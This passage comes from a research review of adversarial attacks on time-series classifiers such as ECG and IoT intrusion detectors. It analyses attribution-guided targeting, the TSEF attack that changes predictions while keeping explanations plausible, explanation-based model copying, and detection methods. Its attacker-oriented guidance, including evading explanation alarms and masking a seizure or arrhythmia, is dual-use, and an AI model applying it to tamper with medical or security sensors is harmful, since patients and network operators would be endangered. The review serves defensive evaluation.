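| FordB | Zero | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| FordB | Noise | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Wafer | Zero | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Wafer | Noise | −0.20 | −0.42 | 0.01 |

In all but one row, nearly all of the success came from one class. On Wafer, which contains sensor readings from chip manufacturing, the same maps looked good when the replacement values were zeros and worse than useless when they were noise. The choice of constant mattered too. On FordB, the score for the worse class was 0.04 when the replacement was 0.5 and −0.08 when it was −1. The ranking of methods also differed from the Utrecht results, since plain gradients often scored close to zero or below.

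Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes. If the replacement values are typical of the predicted class, overwriting the important time steps can strengthen the prediction, even if the attribution map is accurate.

Atrial fibrillation shows how deletion can work in only one direction. A normal heartbeat has a small bump, called the P wave, before the main spike, and this bump is missing in atrial fibrillation. Flattening the P wave makes a normal beat look more like atrial fibrillation. A patient who has the condition has no P wave to flatten, so deletion changes little, even if the attribution map correctly marks where the P wave should be. An attacker who wanted to hide the condition would have to add a P wave, so a poor deletion score for that class would not mean the model is safe.

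Nguyen and colleagues show that evaluating with only one replacement rule can underrate even a perfect map. On a synthetic dataset that was hard to classify, the true map ranked sixth of ten with a single rule and first when they combined four. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) also uses several replacement rules, with random and reversed orders as controls.

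A follow-up study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), used synthetic series with a distinguishing pattern at a known position. In seven of eight datasets, the maps located the pattern better for the class where it was stronger or longer, but in six, they had better degradation scores for the other class. Within each class, the correlation between how well the maps located the pattern and their degradation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

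An attribution map can mark the right part of a signal and still be a poor guide to which changes affect the model. This may be because the network uses only part of the pattern, such as the edges of a sudden rise in level. An attacker would then need to alter only those edges. For choosing targets, measuring how changes affect the model is more useful than checking whether the map marks the right part, although the measured effect still depends on the replacement value.

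### Effects that cancel

A deletion test can also miss influential steps when it removes several at once. Suppose a model gives the probability of an abnormal heartbeat as

$$p = 0.55 + 0.3a - 0.3b + 0.05c + 0.05d,$$

and all four readings are 1, so $p = 0.65$. One map ranks $a$ and $b$ first, which is correct. Another ranks $c$ and $d$ first. Deletion sets a reading to zero.

| Steps deleted | p after the first | p after both | Net change | Sum of the changes |
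|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.60 |
| c, then d | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Deleting $a$ lowers the probability by 0.3 and deleting $b$ raises it by 0.3, so a test that compares only the start and the end prefers the worse map. Jang and colleagues found this problem in the usual tests of time-series explainers. Their remedy, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes the steps one at a time and adds up the changes:

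$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\|_1.$$

Here $x_k$ is the series without the $k$ steps that have the highest absolute scores, and $F$ gives the probabilities of all the classes. With two classes, using both probabilities doubles the sums in the table. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-scoring steps first, and a good map should give a low value.

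On intensive-care records, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of ContraLSP, which learns a mask, and Integrated Gradients. When Jang and colleagues deleted each method's top 20% of readings together, 7.9% of predictions changed for ContraLSP and 2.6% for Integrated Gradients. But when they deleted 50 readings one at a time, ContraLSP had the lowest CPD of the 14 methods tested, at 0.013, compared with 0.342 for Integrated Gradients.

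CPD is a fairer test of whether a map finds influential steps, but whether CPD identifies good targets depends on the attack. If the attacker can only erase readings, cancellation is an obstacle. In the example, erasing $a$ alone pushes the probability below 0.5, and erasing $b$ as well undoes the attack. Such an attacker should rank steps by signed scores and erase only those that support the prediction. Jang and colleagues' figures support this. Deleting the top 10% by Integrated Gradients changed 14.5% of predictions when they ranked by signed scores, and 2.6% when they ranked by absolute scores. They regard the larger effect of signed ranking as a flaw in the test, because signed ranking gave a lower CPD (0.248), but that effect helps an attacker who can only erase readings.

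An attacker who can move each reading up or down doesn't face this obstacle. If each reading can change by up to 0.5, lowering $a$ and raising $b$ reduces the probability from 0.65 to 0.35, while lowering $c$ and $d$ reduces it only to 0.60. PGD chooses a direction for each reading separately, so absolute scores suit it better, and CPD is a more suitable measure of the map.

CPD still depends on the replacement value. In another test on the intensive-care records, Integrated Gradients scored 0.549 and GradientSHAP 0.522 when zeros replaced the readings. When averages replaced them, the scores were 0.243 and 0.250, so the order reversed, though the differences are small.

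### When two maps name different time steps

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. Disagreement is evidence about the methods only if they also share a baseline and treat missing inputs the same way. Gradient saliency and Kernel SHAP measure different things, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. An attacker has better reason to follow saliency if limited to small changes, and SHAP if able to erase readings.

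If two methods meant to estimate the same quantity disagree, at least one of the estimates is poor, and more samples may resolve the disagreement. If one method gives different maps on two surrogates, neither map can be relied on for a third network. Time steps that rank high on several surrogates are probably a better choice, though Arends and colleagues didn't test this.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence when they share most of their calculations, as the pair with a correlation of 0.96 does. A correlation across the whole map is a poor measure of agreement on the few highest-ranked time steps, which are the only ones a sparse attack uses. Changing any one of several sets of steps may be enough to fool the model, so two maps could disagree and both be useful.

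Someone testing their own model can attack the time steps that each map ranks highest, using the same budget for both, and compare the results with attacks on random steps and on steps chosen by a simple rule such as "alter the QRS complex". If both maps lead to successful attacks, the tester has found two weak spots. If neither does better than random steps, the maps are of little use for choosing targets, but the model may still be easy to attack. Steps that both maps rank low aren't necessarily safe, as the attack on padding frames in radar recordings showed.

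The tester should also check individual series, because an attribution map that helps on average may not help against a particular patient's recording. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that deleting the highest-scoring inputs changed forecasts faster than random deletion on average over 30 series, but the advantage varied between series by about as much as its average size. Averaging maps over many patients can reduce errors that differ between recordings. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) averages attributions this way and finds that they fit cardiologists' rules. Such averages suit a developer who wants to know what a model generally relies on. An attacker could use them to choose one part of the heartbeat to target in every patient, but might be able to choose the same part from the cardiologists' rules alone.

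## Changing the prediction while keeping the explanation plausible

The attacks described so far use attribution maps to help decide where to alter a series. An attack can also falsify the map along with the prediction, so that staff who compare the two notice nothing. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, called TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler).

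### Earlier attacks on image explanations

The idea comes from image classification. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs so that the network's prediction stayed the same while the attribution map changed as much as possible. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. The attack worked on gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP), though Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to change.

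Random noise of the same size also changed the maps. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The designed attacks changed the maps much more, but because random noise changes them too, a changed map doesn't by itself indicate an attack.

The maps are fragile because the networks are curved. If $F$ is the class score and $H$ its table of second derivatives, a small perturbation changes the gradient by about

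$$\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H\delta.$$

In a linear model, $H$ is zero, so no perturbation can change the saliency map. In a deep network, small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. The direction that changes the map fastest tended to be nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest, so an attacker can, to some extent, change one without changing the other.

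Saliency still correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the altered input, and the network does behave differently there. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore don't conclude that attribution methods are broken.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, introduced ADV², an attack that targets the prediction and the explanation together. It uses PGD to minimise the sum of two losses, one for missing a chosen class and one for missing a chosen explanation map. In tests on two image networks and four explainers, at least 96% of attacks produced the chosen class, and the maps differed from the originals by over 60% less, on average, than maps under ordinary PGD.

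Zhang and colleagues then targeted explanation maps that made no sense, such as a rectangle at a random position. The attack still produced the chosen class at least 99% of the time, and the resulting maps were closer to the random shape than to the original map. The researchers call this independence between prediction and explanation the prediction–interpretation gap. Each explainer captures only one aspect of how the network works, so an attacker can produce the desired map and still change the prediction.

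An attack designed for one explainer rarely produced a convincing map on another, so running several explainers together may help defend against such attacks. But an attacker who knows about all of them could include them all in the attack's loss. Zhang and colleagues also trained one explainer on attacked images, and ADV² then no longer reproduced the original maps on that explainer.

### The joint objective for time series

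TSEF has the same two aims. The attacker wants the classifier $f$ to predict a class $y'$ and the explainer $E$ to display a reference explanation $A'$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ d\big(E(x+\delta),\,A'\big) \quad \text{such that } f(x+\delta) = y' \ \text{ and } \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures how far the displayed map is from the reference. In practice, the attack replaces the condition on the class with a penalty and minimises

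$$d\big(E(x+\delta),\,A'\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y'\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the class. In the experiments, the reference marks the part of the series that supports the original, correct class, so that someone comparing explanations before and after the attack notices little change.

PGD could minimise this sum directly by altering every cell, which is how Wang and colleagues adapt ADV² to time series. They argue that this works poorly because a plausible explanation usually highlights one short stretch, while altering every cell spreads attribution across the whole series.

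### The theorem on dense changes

Their theorem is about a single step of an ordinary targeted attack, which moves every cell by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction favours the wrong class. Let $\Omega$ be the set of cells in the reference explanation and $n$ the number of cells in the whole table. Under three conditions, the expected total attribution outside the reference is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{(t,d)\notin\Omega} |A_{t,d}(x+\delta)|\Big] \ \ge\ c\,\epsilon\,(n - |\Omega|),$$

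where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. The unwanted attribution therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells outside the reference. For example, suppose the reference covers 20 cells and every other cell gains a score of 0.01. In a table of 400 cells, the unwanted scores add up to 3.8. In a table of 10,200 cells, they add up to about 102.

The conditions apply to some fixed share of the cells outside the reference:

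- Their scores must respond to the attack, changing on average by at least $\gamma$ per unit of $\epsilon$.
- The response must not bend too sharply, with a constant $L$ limiting the curvature.
- On the original series, their average scores must be no higher than a small value $\beta_0$.

After the step, the average score of such a cell is at least $\gamma\epsilon - \beta_0 - L\epsilon^2/2$. If $\epsilon$ lies between $4\beta_0/\gamma$ and $\gamma/(2L)$, this bound is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$, and summing over the cells gives the theorem. A smaller $\epsilon$ might not raise the scores above the original background, and with a larger one the curvature could cancel the effect.

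The theorem depends mainly on the first condition, which assumes that the scores of many outside cells respond to the attack. Wang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the effects of so many input changes are unlikely to cancel exactly. But this shows only that the response isn't zero, and the theorem needs it to stay above the same $\gamma$ however large the table gets. That can't hold for every explainer. Ghorbani and colleagues, for instance, scale each map so that its scores add up to 1, which limits the total outside any region.

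The theorem also doesn't apply directly to ADV², because it covers a step that doesn't take the explainer into account. It is a reason to try a more selective attack, but it doesn't prove that a dense joint attack must fail.

### Learning when and how to edit

TSEF splits the problem in two. A mask determines when to edit, and a frequency filter determines how.

To learn the mask, the attack erases parts of the series and searches for the region whose removal does most to move the class towards $y'$ and the explanation towards $A'$. Each cell has a probability of being selected. One penalty pulls these probabilities towards 0.3 to keep the attack from erasing everything, and another penalises differences between neighbouring time steps, which favours unbroken stretches. The attack updates the probabilities using only the sign of the gradient, because its size depends on the height of the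 reading and tall peaks would otherwise dominate.

This is a search by deletion, followed by an attack that makes only small changes. The search and the attack may need different targets, as in the earlier fault example.

The filter then rewrites the selected stretch as a sum of waves, multiplies each wave by a factor between 0 and 2, and converts the result back. With $M$ for the mask, $\Phi$ for the Fourier transform (which does the rewriting) and $G$ for the factors, the altered series is

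$$\tilde{x} = \Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(M \odot x) \odot G\big) + (1-M)\odot x.$$

A factor of 1 leaves a wave unchanged, 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. SFAttack kept only fast ripples in its perturbation, whereas TSEF can also strengthen or weaken a slow trend. TSEF can't add a wave that the selected stretch lacks. It scales the factors so that the largest change stays just inside the budget.

The mask confines the edit less strictly than the description suggests. Multiplying the waves in a stretch generally also changes readings outside it, and the formula adds those changes to the unselected part of the series. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the final perturbation falls outside the mask.

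The attack repeats both stages for 100 rounds. Each round starts with a new mask and filter, then takes 10 gradient steps on the mask and 20 on the filter.

### Datasets and the measure of agreement

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. Three are synthetic, so the cells that determine the class are known exactly:

- LowVar has two channels. The class depends on which channel contains an unusually steady stretch and on whether that stretch is high or low.
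- SeqComb-UV has one channel and two short stretches that rise or fall. The class depends on the combination, and one class has no such stretches.
- SeqComb-MV hides the same patterns in four channels.

The other three contain heartbeats (ECG), movements recorded by wearable sensors (PAM) and brain recordings (Epilepsy). The main classifier was a transformer, a network that weighs all the time steps against each other, and the explainers were TimeX, TimeX++ and Integrated Gradients.

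Each attack started from a correctly classified series and usually aimed for a random wrong class. On the Epilepsy dataset, it always tried to make a seizure look like normal activity. The attacker had white-box access and could change each reading by up to 10% of the range of the series. Changes this large may be visible. In an ECG that spans 2 millivolts, the limit would be 0.2 millivolts, roughly the height of a P wave.

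Wang and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how well the displayed map matches a reference. The reference was the known or annotated region where one existed, and otherwise the top 10% of the explainer's own map for the unaltered series. As cells are highlighted one by one from the highest score down, precision is the share of highlighted cells that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of reference cells highlighted so far. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. If the reference contains two cells out of ten and the map ranks them first and third, precision is 1 when the first is highlighted and 2/3 when the second is, so AUPRC is about 0.83.

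A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC of about the share of cells in the reference, which is 0.2 in this example. The same AUPRC can therefore be good on one dataset and poor on another. AUPRC also depends only on the order of the attribution scores. If an attack adds a little attribution everywhere but leaves the reference cells ranked highest, AUPRC doesn't fall, although the total in the theorem rises.

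### Success and agreement

The table shows results with TimeX++. Success is the share of attacks that produced the chosen class, and agreement is AUPRC.

| Dataset | PGD success | TSEF success | PGD agreement | TSEF agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.258 | 0.845 |
| ECG | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.639 | 0.713 |
| PAM | 0.597 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.876 |
| Epilepsy | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.658 | 0.912 |

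The clearest result is on LowVar, where TSEF and PGD fooled the classifier equally often, but the explanation stayed mostly on the correct part of the time series under TSEF and scattered under PGD. On SeqComb-MV, TSEF raised agreement from 0.484 to 0.661 with a similar attack success rate.

Integrated Gradients was harder to control. On SeqComb-MV, agreement rose from 0.183 under PGD to 0.334 under TSEF, but it rose only from 0.623 to 0.663 on Epilepsy. This fits what Ghorbani and colleagues found on images.

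The ECG results are much less striking than those on LowVar. Agreement was 0.636 under random noise, 0.639 under PGD, 0.705 under ADV² and 0.713 under TSEF. PGD changed the class in 95% of attacks and disturbed the explanation no more than noise did, so an attacker hardly needed TSEF to avoid detection by someone checking TimeX++ maps. The same was true of SeqComb-UV, where agreement was 0.471 under noise and 0.465 under PGD.

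Wang and colleagues don't report agreement on unaltered series, so noise may have changed these maps, as it did in the image experiments. But if noise and PGD change a map equally, a person can't tell an attack from a noisy sensor by how much the map changed.

The missing baseline also makes the higher scores harder to interpret. On the datasets with known or annotated regions, agreement measures how closely the map matches those regions, which may differ from the explainer's map before the attack. TSEF could have moved a mediocre map closer to the annotation, and someone comparing the maps from before and after the attack might notice that change too.

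Another test on LowVar, PAM and Epilepsy avoids this problem by using the explainer's original map as the reference. The main result holds on LowVar, where agreement was 0.254 under PGD, 0.625 under ADV² and 0.834 under TSEF. Wang and colleagues didn't report this test for ECG.

### Failed attacks in the averages

On the Epilepsy dataset, four out of five attacks left the seizure correctly classified. The agreement scores appear to cover every attacked series, including these failures, but keeping an explanation stable is only an achievement if the prediction changes.

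An attacker needs both aims to succeed on the same series, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happens. The averages allow a worst-case estimate. If every failed attack on Epilepsy had perfect agreement, the successful ones would need average agreement of only about 0.56 to produce the reported 0.912. The same calculation for LowVar gives about 0.82, because few attacks failed. The LowVar result is therefore solid, but the Epilepsy result doesn't show whether the attack often hides a seizure while preserving the explanation.

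A high AUPRC doesn't guarantee a convincing explanation either. Wang and colleagues also report precision averaged over all cut-offs for highlighting a cell. TSEF scored 0.422 on Epilepsy with TimeX++, so on average more than half of the highlighted cells lay outside the reference.

### What the mask and the filter contributed

Wang and colleagues tested the attack without the mask, so that the filter edited the whole series, and without the filter, so that PGD edited the selected stretch. The table gives the success rates.

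| Dataset and explainer | Full TSEF | Without the mask | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar, TimeX++ | 0.848 | 0.754 | 0.657 |
| LowVar, Integrated Gradients | 0.852 | 0.739 | 0.683 |
| SeqComb-MV, TimeX++ | 0.789 | 0.491 | 0.678 |
| SeqComb-MV, Integrated Gradients | 0.781 | 0.544 | 0.660 |

The mask mattered more on SeqComb-MV and the filter more on LowVar. Removing either one usually reduced agreement less than success. On LowVar with TimeX++, agreement fell from 0.845 to 0.796 without the mask and to 0.785 without the filter, both still far above PGD's 0.258. Most of the gain over PGD there probably comes from including the explanation in the objective, rather than from the mask or filter.

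The PGD baseline in Wang and colleagues' paper alters every reading and succeeds about as often as their full attack. This suggests that localising the edit is not necessary for reaching the target class, although they conclude that it is. The mask seems necessary mainly for an attack that edits through the filter.

They also didn't compare the learned mask with a random stretch of the same length, or with the simplest rule available to this attacker, editing the cells in the reference explanation, so it is unclear whether learning the position was worth the effort.

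Another weakness of the comparison with ADV² is that TSEF took about 3,000 gradient steps per series, while Wang and colleagues gave PGD and ADV² between 100 and 300. TSEF and ADV² have the same limit on perturbation size, so any perturbation that TSEF finds is also allowed for ADV², and running ADV² for longer might narrow the gap.

### Other classifiers and transfer

TSEF also achieved higher agreement than PGD and ADV² when TimeX++ explained two other classifiers, but the level of agreement varied widely. On LowVar, it was 0.795 for TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained forecasting model adapted to classification, and 0.584 for a convolutional network.

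On SeqComb-UV with the convolutional network, agreement was only 0.203 for TSEF and 0.157 for PGD. The two stretches that determine the class cover between 10% and 20% of each series, so a random map would score between 0.1 and 0.2. TSEF did better than PGD, but neither produced a map that would pass for the right explanation. TimeX++ may not have found the pattern with this classifier even before the attack. A result on unaltered series would have shown whether it did.

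Wang and colleagues designed attacks on one pair of classifier and explainer and tested them on another pair that was trained separately. Both classifiers were transformers trained on LowVar, and the explainers were TimeX and its successor.

| Planned on | Tested on | Attack | Success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | TimeX | PGD | 0.655 | 0.218 |
| TimeX++ | TimeX | ADV² | 0.651 | 0.275 |
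| TimeX++ | TimeX | TSEF | 0.669 | 0.361 |
| TimeX | TimeX++ | PGD | 0.673 | 0.256 |
| TimeX | TimeX++ | ADV² | 0.668 | 0.339 |
| TimeX | TimeX++ | TSEF | 0.677 | 0.422 |

The misclassification transferred much better than the explanation did. When TSEF attacked TimeX++ directly, attack success was 0.848 and explanation agreement was 0.845. When it crafted the attack on TimeX and applied it to TimeX++, success fell by a fifth and agreement by half. This was an easy case for transfer because the two explainers are closely related and the classifiers share an architecture. Zhang and colleagues' results on images suggest that transfer between very different explainers would be worse.

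TSEF needs the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer, so it can't directly attack query-based explainers such as Kernel SHAP, LIME and Occlusion. To attack those, an attacker would need a differentiable approximation of the explainer or a query-based search. Wang and colleagues didn't test a fully black-box joint attack or any defence. As described, the attack also needs the complete series before it starts, so it suits stored recordings better than live monitoring.

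Tests would have to include an attacker who knows about the defence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a detector that compared predictions before and after smoothing the image caught about 99% of the ADV² attacks on two explainers. Once they added the smoothing to the attack's objective, the detector caught 16.5% on one explainer and 3.4% on the other. The explanation maps remained about as convincing as before.

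### Stable maps and wrong classes

An attribution map shows where the evidence is, and two classes can depend on evidence in the same place. In the ECG dataset, both left and right bundle branch block (delays in the electrical signal on one side of the heart) appear in the QRS complex. If an attack changes the prediction from left to right bundle branch block, an accurate explanation of the wrong prediction should still highlight the QRS complex, so it wouldn't help anyone notice the error.

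The same applies to much of SeqComb, where three of the four classes differ only in whether the same two stretches rise or fall. This may be why the two aims conflicted so little there. When Wang and colleagues made $\lambda$ a hundred times larger on SeqComb-MV, success rose, while agreement fell by only about 0.01.

LowVar is a better test of deception. For any class, two of the three wrong classes depend on the other channel, so an accurate explanation of the new prediction would often have to shift to that channel. The explanation mostly stayed where it was, which suggests that TSEF separated it from the reasons for the prediction.

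An explanation map can stay the same during an attack because the attacker controlled it, because the explainer responds weakly to the change, or because the wrong class depends on the same readings. The unchanged map doesn't show that the class is right in any of these cases. Before treating an unchanged map as a safeguard, a hospital would need to know how often the map changes when its classifier is wrong and how often it changes when the classifier is right.

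The map can still help direct attention. A cardiologist who sees the QRS complex highlighted can read that part of the recording and diagnose it independently. The attack changes each reading by at most a tenth of the range, so the complex may still look like left bundle branch block to a person even though the model classifies it as right bundle branch block. Comparing the cardiologist's diagnosis with the model's could expose an error that comparing two maps would miss, though Wang and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians would notice.

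## What explanations give to attackers and to defenders

Explanations are useful to attackers and defenders as well as to clinicians and network staff. Someone who can query a model may learn from its explanations how to attack it, and an operator can watch for explanations that change when someone tampers with a sensor. A dishonest owner can also build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on. Withholding explanations protects only against outsiders who would learn from them.

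### What a displayed explanation adds

To find out whether displayed explanations help attackers, a study has to run the same attack with and without them. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or extract private data. They write the benefit to the attacker as

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q),$$

where $M$ measures how well attack $A$ does, $o$ is the prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ what the attacker already knows and $Q$ the number of queries. Many of the studies changed other parts of the attack when they added the explanation, so their results don't isolate this difference.

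Counterfactual explanations are probably the most directly useful to an attacker. A counterfactual is a similar input that would have received a different prediction. For example, a network operator might tell a user that a blocked connection would have been allowed if it had lasted two seconds instead of nine. This counterfactual is almost an adversarial example, and the attacker only has to check that the shorter connection still serves their purpose. Without the explanation, an attack such as HopSkipJump needs many queries to find such an input.

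According to Siqueira and colleagues, Kuppa and Le-Khac's four black-box attacks from 2021 used explanations to evade antivirus software, copy models and infer sensitive data. In the copying attack, counterfactuals worked better than predictions alone.

Gradient maps can also save an attacker queries. A service that displays signed gradient saliency reveals in one query the gradient that a black-box attacker would otherwise have to estimate one reading at a time. In an image study that Oksuz and colleagues review, training a copy of a digit classifier to 95% accuracy took ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label-only queries. A map of absolute values would help less, because PGD needs the gradient's sign to move each reading in the right direction.

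Rankings from SHAP and LIME seem to add much less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these rankings with Autolycus, an existing attack that trains a surrogate on the target model's outputs. Autolycus repeatedly alters an input's highest-ranked features and queries the target again. The researchers replaced those features with randomly chosen ones and kept everything else the same.

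Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, the surrogate agreed with the target less often on average with SHAP or LIME rankings than with random features. The difference was 0.16 percentage points for SHAP and 0.64 for LIME, both within the range of chance. Rankings helped with some models and hurt with others, and the effect of SHAP ranged from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 9.8.

LIME also divides each continuous feature into bins and reports the edges of the bin that contains the current value, and this information did help attackers. Autolycus places its next queries just outside those edges, which increased agreement by up to 41 points. But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of a background dataset and don't depend on the model. Attackers who calculated quartiles from their own data did just as well on average, and for some models, one example per class was enough.

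The researchers then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that uses no explanations. It calculates its own bin edges, spreads its queries more widely and searches for the boundary between classes. The table shows how often the surrogate agreed with the target. Pendigits describes handwritten digits by 16 coordinates along the path of the pen, so it is the closest of the six datasets to a time series.

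| Dataset and model | Autolycus, full LIME | Autolycus, edges withheld | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, decision tree | 77.6% | 39.7% | 89.9% |
| Crop, naive Bayes | 80.9% | 56.0% | 75.4% |
| Pendigits, logistic regression | 67.5% | 48.9% | 86.1% |
| Pendigits, nearest neighbours | 62.8% | 62.5% | 68.9% |

An attacker who adapts can usually do better without any explanations than Autolycus did with them, so a service that tested only Autolycus would overestimate how much withholding the edges protects its model. But when attackers had data for only 6 of 17 crops or 4 of 10 digits, the service's edges gave them a 5.4-point advantage over edges they had calculated themselves. All the attackers saw the model's probabilities and knew what type of model it was.

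These experiments measure how well an attacker can copy a model, which is only a first step towards altering a sensor reading. Any perturbation planned on the copy still has to work on the real model.

Explanations can leak private data too. In another study from the review, adding counterfactuals raised an attacker's accuracy from 58% to 77% in guessing whether an EEG recording was in the training data. An explanation can also reveal the reading it explains. In the earlier fault example, the score was $3x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$ and the SHAP values were 0.3, 2 and 0.5. Anyone who knows the weights can divide each SHAP value by its weight to recover the readings, 0.1, 2 and 1. Recovery from more complex models is only approximate, but a leaked explanation could still help an attacker choose a false heart rate that fits the patient's other vital signs.

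### Attackers who compute their own explanations

Attackers can use explanations even against a service that doesn't display any. *Explanation-guided adversarial example attacks* (2024) introduced MEAttack, which builds its own explanation of the target from queries and uses it to choose changes to the input. Its success rate was 4.5% to 47.4% higher than that of AutoZOOM, an earlier query-based attack, and it used 2.6 to 4.2 times fewer queries. Explanations can therefore be worth computing even when the attacker needs queries to build them. These results don't show that displaying explanations is dangerous, because the target never displayed any.

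Attackers can also use explanations of a surrogate model. *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2021) relies on explanations transferring between image models, and uses them to limit the perturbation to the part of the picture that matters most. The disagreement between the Utrecht networks suggests that explanations will transfer less reliably between models of heart recordings.

The insider in Siqueira and colleagues' scenario can get explanations most easily, because anyone with the model can run SHAP on it privately. To defend against such an attacker, a hospital has to protect the model and its training data. Okada and colleagues also computed SHAP values themselves, from the outputs of the intrusion detectors they attacked, so an operator would have to restrict those outputs as well as the explanations.

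### Explanations as an alarm

If tampering changes an explanation, an operator could treat the change as a warning. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026) measured how far SHAP and LIME rankings move under attack, using three public datasets of traffic from connected devices. BoT-IoT simulates devices such as a smart fridge and a weather station. Edge-IIoT covers more than ten types of device, including heart-rate and water-level sensors, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine commercial devices infected with botnet software.

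Munilla and Khammas used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an input into another class. They compared the ten highest-ranked features before and after the attack for 100 records per dataset. An overlap of 1 means the same ten features appear in both lists. The last column gives the average overlap expected from two random lists.

| Dataset | Features | SHAP overlap | LIME overlap | Random lists |
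|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The overlap of 0.45 on BoT-IoT is lower than chance, so the features that SHAP ranked highest before the attack were less likely than others to rank highest afterwards, perhaps because SHAP was then explaining a different class. The LIME results need some caution because the mean and confidence interval are identical to three decimal places on two of the datasets, which may be a reporting error.

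Large shifts like these aren't yet enough to detect an attack, because Munilla and Khammas didn't measure how much explanations change without one. Kernel SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so running either one twice on the same record can give different rankings. In *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024) repeated both methods on data from self-driving cars and found SHAP more consistent than LIME. Real changes in traffic and ordinary sensor noise also make explanations vary.

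An operator also never sees the unaltered version of a suspicious record, so an alarm has to compare the explanation with some other reference. It could sound when

$$d\big(E(x_t),\, R\big) > \tau,$$

where $E(x_t)$ is the current explanation, $R$ is a typical explanation for recent inputs with the same predicted class, $d$ measures the difference and $\tau$ is the threshold. A useful threshold exists only if attacks usually push the difference above it and ordinary variation rarely does.

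When attacks are uncommon, a useful alarm must very rarely flag normal inputs. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

Staff want explanations that stay stable under attack, and Munilla and Khammas regard an explainer as robust if its ranking survives one. But an alarm that monitors explanations can detect an attack only if they change. An attacker can therefore avoid the alarm by deliberately keeping the explanation unchanged, as TSEF does.

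Kalam and Poravi (2026) reviewed about 60 time series studies published up to June 2025. They found that most methods that use explanations to detect attacks, especially those based on SHAP, were slow and could produce unstable explanations when the data were noisy. LRP is fast enough for real-time use but has to be adapted to each type of network. Few studies tested detection against subtle attacks on part of a series, the kind attackers produce when they use attributions to choose which part to change.

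### Finding tampered sensors by leaving them out

An operator who knows that an attack is under way still needs to know which sensor to replace. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a feature-removable model, a network that can classify a series with some of its sensors left out. The operator runs it once with all the sensors and once without each device. A device $r$ is suspicious if, for some class $c$,

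$$f_c(x) > \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus r}) > \beta,$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the input without that device's readings, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are thresholds. If a false prediction depends on one tampered device, removing the device should make the false class much less likely.

This is essentially Occlusion applied to whole devices. It avoids one weakness of ordinary deletion tests because the network trains on inputs with randomly missing sensors, so a missing device is not unusual. The final layer can also give several classes a high probability at once, so the network can report both standing and sitting when data from the remaining sensors doesn't distinguish them.

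The tests used 12 physical activities and devices on the chest, wrist and ankle. The attacker controlled all the sensors on one device and knew the model in detail. The method identified 92% of the tampered devices, and 72% of the devices it flagged had been tampered with. With suitable thresholds, it missed fewer than 3% of attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6% of normal inputs. At one classification every ten seconds, a 6% rate would mean about 22 false alarms an hour.

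The method's accuracy in finding the attacked device depends on how much the sensors overlap in what they measure. When an attack on the wrist device made standing look like sitting, the method found that device only 79% of the time, because the data from the other two devices was also consistent with sitting. When an attack on the chest device made lying down look like knee bending, only 22% of the devices the method flagged had been attacked.

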